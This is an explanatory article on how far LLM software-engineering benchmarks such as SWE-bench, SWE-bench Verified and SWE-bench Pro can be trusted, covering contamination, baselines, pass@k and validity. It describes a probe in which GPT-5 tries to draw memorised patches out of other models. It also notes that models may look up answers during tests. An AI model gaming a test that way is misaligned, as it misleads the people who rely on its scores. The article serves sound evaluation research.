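# How far can studies of language models in software engineering be trusted? Contamination, baselines, datasets and reporting

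## How are language models tested on software engineering, and what makes a test valid?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is source code, so LLMs can write programs as well as prose, and software engineering researchers have spent several years studying how well they do it. In a typical study, researchers give a model a few hundred programming tasks, grade the answers automatically and report the share that were right. They then draw a broader conclusion, such as that models can now repair bugs or that a new technique finds more security holes than earlier ones. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on the tasks, the grader, the comparison, the model and the data, and problems with any of these can go unnoticed.

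Studies of language models now make up a large share of software engineering research. At the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the field's flagship conference, 5 of 207 research-track papers had "LLM" in the abstract in 2023, compared with 144 of 321 (45%) in 2026, according to *What Survives the Next Model?* (Salsabil, Saha and colleagues, 2026). Some of that rise probably reflects a change in vocabulary, since early papers could study a language model without using the abbreviation. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) gives a hand-checked count of 11 ICSE papers that prompt a language model in 2023, about twice as many as the keyword finds, and 91 of 246 in 2025. The 2023 share was therefore a little higher than 2%, but the growth is real. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026)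 also includes the conference's industry track and goes back to 2019, before the boom, and still finds that 488 of 1,918 papers rely on LLMs.

### Tasks, benchmarks, baselines and scaffolds

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering*, found 291 benchmarks released before June 2025, for work that ranges from writing requirements to running live systems. Five tasks recur in this literature. In code generation, the model gets a description of a function and writes the function. In program repair, it gets faulty code and has to produce a working version. In test generation, the model writes tests, and researchers measure how much of the program those tests exercise, often as branch coverage, the share of the program's decision branches that run at least once. In vulnerability detection, the model has to tell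 functions with a security flaw from functions without one. In issue fixing, the broadest of the five, the model gets an entire codebase and a user's bug report or feature request, and has to find the code that needs to change and edit it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for grading the answers, which researchers use to compare systems. The grading rule matters as much as the tasks. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes RepairBench, a set of 574 buggy Java methods with two grading rules. One checks whether the model's first fix passes all the tests, and the other checks whether its structure matches the human-written fix. A good repair that differs in structure from the human's can pass the first check and fail the second.

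A baseline is the method that researchers compare a new technique against, such as an older repair program that uses no language model or a plain prompt to the same model. A new tool that fixes 40% of the bugs in a collection is a large improvement over a baseline that fixes 10%, but it does worse than a baseline that fixes 45%.

A scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. On its own a model only produces text. The scaffold shows the model the state of the project, and the model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The scaffold then carries out the action, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats the process. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that on a 300-task version of the benchmark SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold that only looked up relevant files, and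 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. A good scaffold can be small if the model is strong. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported 65% on a later version of the benchmark with a scaffold of 100 lines of Python. A score therefore belongs to a model and a scaffold together, and a paper that attributes it to the model alone leaves out the scaffold's contribution.

### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark for issue fixing, and many of the arguments about validity concern it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) created it in *SWE-bench* because the coding benchmarks of the time mostly consisted of self-contained puzzles with answers a few lines long. They wanted tasks from real software projects, so they took them from GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code. Each project has a repository, which holds its code and history. Users report problems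 as "issues". A developer with a solution submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes, and the maintainers merge it into the project if they accept it.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files, a sign that the developer had written tests for the fix. They then ran the tests twice for each candidate, once with only the new tests added to the old code and once with the developer's fix added as well. They discarded candidates that would not install or run, and those in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 pull requests.

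In the benchmark, the model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the tests or the reference patch, which is the change the human developers made. The grader applies the model's change to the code and runs two groups of tests. The first group checks that the problem is gone, and these tests must go from failing to passing. The second group, the regression tests, checks that the change has broken nothing else, and these tests passed before and must still pass. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

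The tasks are set in large codebases, which average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average reference patch touches 33 lines. When the benchmark came out, the best model with an ordinary file search was Anthropic's Claude 2, which solved 1.96% of the tasks.

SWE-bench takes its tasks and tests from existing projects, which saves the work of writing new ones. But the developers wrote those tests to check their own fixes, not to grade solutions from someone who had read only the issue. By 2024 OpenAI suspected that this made some tasks nearly impossible, and that SWE-bench was underestimating models' abilities.

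OpenAI and the SWE-bench team therefore hired 93 developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague to be a fair task and whether the tests rejected valid solutions. The worst of the three ratings counted, and a 2 or a 3 on either question removed the task. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. With a few other problems included, the filter removed 68.3% of the tasks. One pessimistic reviewer out of three was enough to remove a task, and OpenAI itself called the filter probably overzealous, so that figure is not an estimate of how much of SWE-bench was broken. From the roughly 540 remaining tasks, the team selected 500 for SWE-bench Verified, taking as many as it could that would need over an hour of a developer's work and choosing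 the rest at random.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had solved 16% of the original benchmark, solved 33.2% of the new one. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks. But the success rate also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks and not only hard ones.

Verified scores then became standard in model announcements. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, and in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 93.9%, a result discussed in a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*.

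### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

The simplest score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a system solves when it gets one attempt at each. The SWE-bench percentages above are pass@1 scores. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a working program on one run and a broken one on the next. One attempt per task is therefore a noisy measurement, and it doesn't show whether the model would have succeeded on a second or third try.

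Hence pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who also introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests (small automatic checks of a single function). For each task, let the model make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. Then

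pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible handful of k attempts, and the top counts the handfuls that contain nothing but failures. So the fraction is the chance that all k attempts fail, and one minus that is the chance that at least one works. The score for the benchmark is the average over its tasks.

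Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a task and 3 are correct. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 possible handfuls, of which 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92. (It is tempting to take the 0.30 and compute 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.)

So the same model can score 0.30 or 0.92 on the same task, and both numbers are correct because they describe different situations. A high pass@5 is useful to someone who can tell which of the five programs is correct, which is often hard. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to choose among them, but only 44.5% when they chose the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average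 probability. A programmer waiting for a suggestion seldom has a finished set of tests, so the 44.5% is much closer to their situation.

A stricter measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, and it is the one to use for a system that has to work every time. In the example above, the probability that two attempts out of two are correct is 3/45, or about 0.07.

### Four kinds of validity

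A score can be calculated correctly and still not support the conclusion drawn from it. Software engineers usually group the ways this can happen under four kinds of validity. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (Gomes, Palomba and colleagues, 2026) summarises this scheme, which comes from a textbook by Wohlin and colleagues.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, a HumanEval score is weak evidence of "programming ability" because the benchmark contains only short standalone functions, while most real programming happens inside large existing codebases.

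Internal validity is the degree to which the cause a study names, and not something else, produced the effect. If a new repair tool beats another tool but runs on a newer model, the newer model may account for the entire improvement.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds beyond the tasks, models and people in the study. *Breaking the Silence* (Sallou, Durieux and Panichella, 2024) cites an experiment in which tests written by language models covered over 69% of the branches in HumanEval but only 2% in SF110, a collection of Java projects.

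Conclusion validity is whether the data are statistically strong enough to support the claim. If two models score 61% and 63% in one run each, and repeated runs of the same model differ by four points, the results do not show which model is better.

Real cases rarely involve only one kind of validity problem. The models may have done so much better on HumanEval than on SF110 because HumanEval's functions are simple. Or they may have been trained on the benchmark (contamination), since HumanEval is on GitHub, where model developers collect much of their training data, while SF110 is on SourceForge. In that case, the 69% partly measures memory, and the problem is also one of construct validity. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the two coverage figures alone.

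Construct validity is the hardest of the four to check, because nobody can observe an ability directly and compare it with the score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, points out that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if its link to the ability is weak. Psychologists check their own tests indirectly, by seeing whether two tests of the same trait agree with each other more than they agree with tests of different traits. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tried this on 56 AI benchmarks with 53 models. A popular benchmark for social bias ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks. Benchmarks for supposedly different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with each other as well as benchmarks for the same capability did. The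 study included only tasks with a single question and answer, so it does not cover benchmarks like SWE-bench, where a model works through many steps. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. Baltes and colleagues note that neither HumanEval nor pass@k has ever gone through a rigorous validation of this sort.

### Which way a flaw pushes

Flaws in a benchmark can make models look better or worse than they are, and many make them look worse. Finding a flaw is therefore not enough to conclude that the models are worse than the benchmark suggests.

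Contamination inflates a model's score, as do tests that check too little and accept wrong answers. A weak baseline inflates the apparent advantage of a new technique. Tests that require details not given in the task lower the score by rejecting correct solutions. A poorly designed scaffold also lowers it, as with GPT-4's 2.7%.

Some flaws can either lower or raise a score, depending on the model. For example, a hidden test may work only if the new function has a particular name that the issue doesn't give. A model that wasn't trained on the reference patch will probably use another name and fail, however good its code is, while a model that was trained on it may reproduce the name and pass. The gap between their scores then reflects a difference in training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports evidence that models trained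 on the problems were more likely to succeed, because they had the extra information that the tests required.

Whether a test is valid also depends on the kind of claim its score is used to support. A flaw that lowers every model's score by ten points invalidates the claim "models can solve 60% of real issues" but does not affect the claim "model A is better than model B". A flaw that affects only some of the models can invalidate both.

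The 2024 clean-up of SWE-bench was much better suited to catching tasks that were unfairly hard than tasks that were too easy to pass. Reviewers had to rate every task for two flaws that make scores too low: vague descriptions and tests that reject correct solutions. They had only an optional comment box for reporting the opposite flaw, tests that a wrong solution could pass.

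## How much do scores owe to models having seen the answers in training?

Reviewers can spot vague issues and unfair tests by reading a task, but they cannot tell from it whether a model saw the solution in training. A clean-up like the one behind SWE-bench Verified therefore cannot remove contamination. Strong evidence now indicates that models have seen many of the benchmark's answers. It is harder to estimate how many points this adds to their scores, and the best attempts date from 2026.

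### How tasks get into training data

Model developers collect code from GitHub, usually as a snapshot of each repository close to the training cutoff, the date after which they add no more data. If the maintainers of Django, a web framework and one of SWE-bench's 12 projects, fixed a bug in 2019, the fix is still in a 2024 snapshot. A model trained on that snapshot sees the corrected code in an ordinary source file, even if nobody ever copies the benchmark. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, searched The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code, for the source repositories of six bug-fixing benchmarks and found more than 85% of them. More than half of the benchmarks' reference patches were still present in their projects' code.

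A model can have seen the answers to a benchmark in training even if the benchmark was released after the model. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) found that codegen-multi, a model from 2022, was unusually familiar with the files behind SWE-bench Lite, the 300-task version of SWE-bench released a year later. Some of the fixes in SWE-bench Lite date back to 2017.

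Benchmark tasks also reach training data by more direct routes. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) traced leaked tasks to their sources in the training data of StarCoder, an open model. One GitHub user had uploaded a copy of QuixBugs, a benchmark of 40 small faulty programs, and all 40 were in the data. Many other leaks came from people who post their solutions to LeetCode problems. LeetCode is a programming practice site that benchmark designers also draw on. For SWE-bench, the data contained the GitHub issues themselves. Release notes and online discussions of the benchmark can also include details of a fix.

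A model trained on this material may reproduce the reference patch word for word. It may recall only a detail, such as the name of a new function or the file that needed the change. Or it may retain nothing about the task but be familiar with the project, including its layout and naming habits, as an experienced contributor would be. Verbatim recall makes a test result almost worthless as evidence of skill, while familiarity with a project is arguably a skill. Most methods for detecting contamination have trouble distinguishing these cases.

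### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to look for the benchmark in the training data, which outsiders can do only if the developer has published the data. Zhou and colleagues did this for 83 benchmarks. Their program split every benchmark sample and every training file into overlapping pairs of words. It flagged a sample and a file as a possible match if more than 70% of the distinct word pairs in the two appeared in both. Two annotators then read each of the 6,643 flagged matches, and the team confirmed 28% as real duplicates.

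On average, 4.8% of the samples in a Python benchmark had leaked, 2.8% in a Java benchmark and 0.7% in a C or C++ benchmark. The rate was 10.6% for SWE-bench Verified and only 0.41% for Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs that repair researchers have used since 2014.

These low figures apply to one family of models, and the search misses many fixes that are present. A ten-line fix in a thousand-line file makes up so little of the file's text that the two don't match. This is probably the main reason Wu and colleagues get a much higher number. They checked whether each reference patch was in its project's code just before a model's training cutoff. For Anthropic's Claude 4 models, this was true of 326 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 65%.

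A looser definition of a match also raises the count. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, compared HumanEval and MBPP, a similar benchmark, with two public training collections, the Pile and the Stack, and counted similar programs as well as copies. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) reports their figures for the Stack, where 63.4% of HumanEval and 50.8% of MBPP had a match with a similarity score above 80. Zhou and colleagues found 1.8% and 0.4%. Some of the gap arises because StarCoder's developers had already removed copies of both benchmarks from their data. But a three-line function that adds up a list will also resemble thousands of others, so a close match of that kind isn't necessarily a leak.

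### Reading the model's probabilities

When the training data are secret, researchers have to look for traces in the model. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. For a text of N tokens, the negative log-likelihood is

NLL = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | tokens before i)

A low value means that the model predicted the text easily, and a text that appeared many times in its training data should score close to zero.

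Ramos and colleagues measured negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when text is more predictable to a model, on the corrected files from several bug benchmarks and on files from new 2024 repositories. The NLL of codegen-multi was 0.15 on Defects4J and 5.63 times as high on new Java code. They also had the model continue each file from several points and counted how often its next five tokens were exactly right. This happened 82% of the time on Defects4J, 34 percentage points more than on new code. In one case the model reproduced the rest of a solution verbatim, including the programmers' comments. Signs of memorization were much weaker in Llama 3.1, a 2024 model trained on far more data. For that model, Defects4J was only slightly more predictable than a benchmark made to avoid leaks.

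So these tests can expose heavy memorisation, but later work suggests they can do little else. Zhou and colleagues used the leaks they had confirmed by hand to test perplexity, which is the exponential of the NLL. They took 1,300 samples, half of them leaked, and classified the half with the lowest perplexity as leaked. This was right 40–50% of the time, no better than chance. Wu and colleagues found that four probability-based methods could often detect whether a model had trained on a project but, when it had, could hardly detect whether a particular fix was in the training data. The probabilities that such tests require are also rarely available for commercial models.

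A related method changes the input slightly and measures how fast performance falls, on the theory that memorised answers fail when the input changes. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) renamed variables or reworded instructions in five steps for eight open models and 19 benchmarks. Their score is the largest drop in performance from one step to the next. Defects4J scored 0.2–0.4, against 0.5–0.8 for other repair benchmarks, and CVEFixes, a set of security fixes, stayed below 0.1. They argue that these low scores challenge the common suspicion that both benchmarks have leaked into training data.

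There are reasons to doubt that reading. The paper points out that a model which has seen many copies of a text may tolerate small changes to it, so heavy memorisation could look like understanding. A high score is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the model never understood the problem. ConDefects had the highest scores of the repair benchmarks, yet Zhou and colleagues had found only 0.3% of it in StarCoder's training data. If the theory were right, a benchmark with so few leaks should score low, so the test may mostly be measuring difficulty.

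### Asking the model for the answer

The simplest way to test a commercial model for contamination is to ask it for the solution. OpenAI automated this in February 2026, in the study that led it to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. For every task, it gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and told it to probe a target model for contamination. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns, in which it could change its questions and the target's instructions, and write the first words of the target's reply. After each turn, a judge model recorded how much new, task-specific information the target had revealed and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer to the target, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

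All three produced details of at least some tasks, though the three published examples are not equally convincing:

- Gemini received only the ID of a Django task about usernames. It described the bug and wrote out the fix, a change of two characters in a pattern that appears in two places, with the right file and line numbers. It's hard to explain this without exposure to the task.
- GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a sentence, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right method and wrote the new check, which also covers a missing password. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch. In fact the model put the check too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name, where it would reject some valid logins.
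- Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. But the reference patch *deletes* those lines. They were in Astropy before the fix, and the model would see them anyway when it opened the file during the test. The example shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, and is weak evidence that it had seen the solution.

OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. These tasks came to light in an audit of the tests, which a later section covers. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and the release notes for Django 4.1 mention it.

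The probe establishes exposure, but OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks with strong contamination or estimate how many points it added to scores. GPT-5 was given the answers and had 15 attempts to draw them out, help that a model taking the test does not get. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which gives a rough sense of scale, but some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, and exposure could also have helped on fair tasks. OpenAI ran the same procedure on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and milder cases and no complete patch, which makes it less likely that the procedure simply finds contamination everywhere.

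Developers have continued to report such signs. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points to footnotes in two launch announcements. OpenAI mentioned evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro when it launched GPT-5.5, and Anthropic said when it launched Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports proportions from a slower version of the probe, with human experts in place of GPT-5. The experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, from general to specific, without showing any code. After each piece, they checked whether the model's answer contained correct details that they had not yet revealed. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled the patch or the tests on more than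 18%. The 18% is stronger evidence that models had seen the answers, because the 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function. Some of those could be good guesses, since a bug in Django's username validator, for example, is quite likely to be in a file called `validators.py`.

### Naming the file without the code

The same difficulty affects the best-known study of the subject, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025). The researchers gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed the change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas, no model scored much above half. Some issues mention the file, but with those removed, o3 still scored 70% on Verified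 and 47% on the outside projects.

Newer issues from SWE-bench's own projects help to separate memory of a task from familiarity with its project. Scores on these were lower than on Verified, but the size of the drop is unclear because the paper's text and chart give different scores for the best model (68% in one and 59% in the other). Scores were also a little lower on SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified subset, which Liang and colleagues see as a sign that models have memorised the Verified tasks in particular. This difference could also arise because the 2024 reviewers removed tasks with vague descriptions, which should make the issues in Verified easier to trace to a file even for a model that has never seen them.

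In two further tests, models had to write code. In the first, the researchers deleted the functions that the reference patch changes and had the model write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. Up to 34.9% of the five-token sequences in the output matched the real solution on Verified, against at most 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. File names can't explain that gap, so it is better evidence that models remember particular solutions. In the second, the model saw only the code before a fix and had to continue it. o3-mini reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%. But many fixes are only a line or two long, and the test wasn't run on fresh tasks, so we can't say how many of these matches a model would get by chance.

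Models rely on file names. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, picked the right file from a list for 62.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite. When aliases replaced the real paths, that fell to 42.0%. But a descriptive file name also helps a programmer who is new to the project, so the 20-point drop doesn't measure leaked answers.

### From exposure to points

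Seeing a fix in training adds nothing to a model's score if the model retained nothing from it or could have solved the task anyway. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the ten best systems all failed even though the patches had been available for training. In 16 of them, the systems edited the wrong place. All ten also solved 61 tasks whose patches had not been available.

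Researchers can estimate the effect by comparing a model's scores on leaked and unleaked tasks. Zhou and colleagues did this with a version of StarCoder on APPS, a set of problems from programming websites. The model solved 4.4% of the leaked problems at the first attempt and 0.9% of the others, which they describe as 4.9 times higher. But they had found only 108 leaked problems in APPS, so the 4.4% is five solved problems at most. The earlier study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan had far more matches. Ganhotra reports that it found a performance gap of between 32% and 62.5% between the examples most and least similar to the training data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of leakage, because the problems that people copy and discuss most are often the easy, standard ones, which a model would do better on anyway.

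Comparing scores on tasks from before and after the training cutoff has the opposite problem, since the newer tasks may be harder. Zhou and colleagues cite an early study in which ChatGPT did up to five times worse on LeetCode problems from after January 2022, and benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench now date their problems to allow this comparison. Comparisons between an old benchmark and a new one are weaker still. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, and conclude that the higher scores were partly a product of training data. But SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder tasks by design, as they acknowledge, so the size of the gap is very weak evidence about contamination.

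*BenchChecker* makes its estimate within a single benchmark. It first tests whether a model trained on a project by giving it the start of snippets to complete. The snippets recur in the project, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from context. If a model with no exposure to the project would complete each snippet correctly 10% of the time, it would get 6 or more right out of 20 only about once in 90 tries, so such a score is good evidence that the project was in the training data. Every commercial model tested positive for every project. The method then checks whether each task's reference patch was in the project's code just before the cutoff, and removes the task if it was.

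On the tasks that remained, the scores of the ten best systems of October 2025 fell by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original value. The top system went from 78.8% to 74.7%. But the remaining tasks were also harder on average: those that take a developer over an hour made up 9% of the full benchmark and 15% of the remaining tasks. We can correct for this with the published results. If the top system had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 76.3% on the new mix, so contamination could explain only 1.6 of the 4.1 points it lost. The same calculation leaves 5.3 of 8.3 points for the system with the largest drop, and 7.1 of 9.5 for GPT-4, from 2023. Even these remainders may have other causes, since a fix that the maintainers later rewrote may have been in trickier code to begin with.

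Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination matters less for newer models. Liang and colleagues found that exact matches rose with each generation of Claude, from 12.1% to 31.6%. Both can be true if newer models retain more of the answers but depend less on them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues come closest to a causal estimate. They changed how the code looked but kept the bug and the tests the same. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, could become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the functions, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behavior. A model that relies on having seen the project before should do worse on the disguised tasks. To check that the disguise doesn't simply make tasks harder, the researchers also applied it to 110 tasks that were newer than the model.

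| Model | Tasks | Solved, original code | Solved, disguised code | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Verified, all 500 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20.5 → 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Verified, all 500 | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 → 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Verified, all 500 | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 → 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Verified, the 300 with most signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51.0 → 92.4 |
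| GPT-5.4-mini | 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | 17.3% | 15.8 → 17.1 |

On the full benchmark, the disguise lowered three models' scores by 6.0 to 11.2 points. The comparison with newer tasks is encouraging but small. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of the 110, and if the disguise had reduced that number in the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, a difference that chance could easily hide. The number of actions is better evidence. It rose by 76% on Verified but only 8% on the newer tasks, so most of the extra work on Verified seems to come from losing something familiar.

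Renaming accounted for most of the drop. On its own it lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered one model's score by 2 points and didn't affect the other two. Over 80% of the additional actions went into exploring the code. In one Django task, the agent submitted the same patch with and without the disguise, but took 217 actions instead of 37 when the disguise was on. The models therefore seem to have lost familiarity with the code more than memory of the fixes. The 6 to 11 point drop is an estimate of the combined effect of familiarity and recall. It could be too low, because a model may still recognise Django under its new names.

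Whether those points count as inflation depends on the claim being made. Someone who works on Django, or builds websites with it, benefits from a model that knows the framework well, so the original score is more relevant to them. A company with a private codebase that no model has seen should expect something closer to the disguised score. Comparisons between models can also change, because some models lost more points than others. GPT-5.4-mini was 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 on the original code but 0.6 points behind it on the disguised code.

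## Do fresh, private and sealed benchmarks solve the problem?

A company that wants to know how a model will do on unseen code needs a benchmark whose answers the model has not seen. Designers have tried to build one by using tasks newer than the model, rewriting old tasks, keeping tasks private and writing new ones from scratch. All of these methods can reduce contamination, but they may still allow run-time leakage, in which the model looks up an answer during the test. Current models can do this because they work with a command line and often an internet connection.

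### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have learned a fix written after its developer stopped collecting training data. LiveCodeBench applies this idea to short programming problems. It collects new problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and, as Ganhotra notes, dates them, so researchers can score each model only on problems from after its training cutoff. In the original 2024 study, the scores of DeepSeek's coding models dropped sharply on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards, close to the models' cutoff. This is fairly good evidence of contamination, since there is no obvious reason why LeetCode's problems would have become much harder in the same month.

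Fresh tasks are harder to produce for issue fixing, because someone has to install each project as it stood before the fix and get its tests to run. *SWE-rebench* (2025) automates this work and provides a benchmark of 294 tasks from 169 repositories, compared with 12 repositories in SWE-bench. The SWE-rebench team also runs the models itself. The paper points out that developers often report SWE-bench scores from a single run, with retries and elaborate scaffolds that they tuned on parts of SWE-bench. It compares the two benchmarks and concludes that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

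SWE-bench-Live, also from 2025, began with 1,319 tasks from issues opened since 2024. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 19% of them, compared with 43% of SWE-bench Verified. Contamination may not explain much of that gap, because the newer tasks also come from a wider range of projects and didn't go through the human review that removed unfair tasks from Verified.

The main problem with fresh tasks is that they go stale. A bug fixed in March is no use for testing a model whose training data run to June, so the designers have to keep replacing tasks, and scores from different months come from different tests. If one model scores 50% in March and another scores 55% in June, the June tasks may have been easier. Running the first model on the June tasks solves this, as long as that model is still available. Small samples are another problem. With 294 tasks, a score near 50% has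 a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and with 50 tasks from a single month it would be about 14.

Fresh benchmarks also don't prevent run-time leakage, because the fix for a bug in an open-source project is on the web from the day the maintainers merge it.

### Rewritten tasks

Designers can instead keep the old tasks and change how they look, as in the disguise experiment that lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6 to 11 points. Rewriting tasks takes less work than finding new ones, and designers can reuse the original tests, which makes the old and new scores easier to compare.

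But a rewrite can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memory, for example by replacing an informative name with a vague one. To check for this, the designers still need fresh tasks, because they must compare results with a large control group of tasks that the model can't have seen. Once the rewritten tasks are public, they can also enter training data.

### How SWE-bench Pro was meant to resist contamination

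The most ambitious attempt to combine several defences came from Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing models. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained projects and divided them into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale only |
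| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups | Scale only, with scores published |

The open-source projects all have "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which let anyone use and change the code but require anyone who distributes software built from it to release their own source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. The protection depends on companies choosing not to use the code, since it is as easy to download as any other. A Hacker News commenter who identified as one of the benchmark's authors called the licence rule "a best attempt at decontamination" and said that only the commercial set offered real decontamination.

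The tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 need a change of only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues excluded fixes of that size, and their reference patches change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files. They took at most about 100 tasks from any one project, which limits how much a model can gain from knowing a single codebase well.

People rewrote each issue, added requirements based on the tests, and listed the names of any functions or classes that the tests expected. This was meant to make the tasks fair, but it should also help against contamination, because a model no longer gains anything by remembering those names from the reference patch.

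Early results looked promising. Models that scored over 70% on Verified got at most 23.3% on the public set. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended the benchmark as a replacement for Verified.

### Why scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. By then the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and an audit had found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The rise doesn't prove that the answers had leaked, because several other things changed over those months, including how the models were tested.

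GPT-5 scored the 23.3% in a scaffold that evidently suited it badly. When Deng and colleagues had a judge model sort the failed runs, 63% of GPT-5's had ended without a submission, nearly always because of trouble with the tools. Scale also capped spending on the early runs, which "limits the model performance", according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Scale later ran the same models with no spending limit and up to 250 turns. On its leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 now has 41.8% with its reasoning effort set to high, and Claude Sonnet 4 has gone from 17.6% to 42.7%. GPT-5's gain of 18.5 points, which came without a new model, is about a third of the whole rise.

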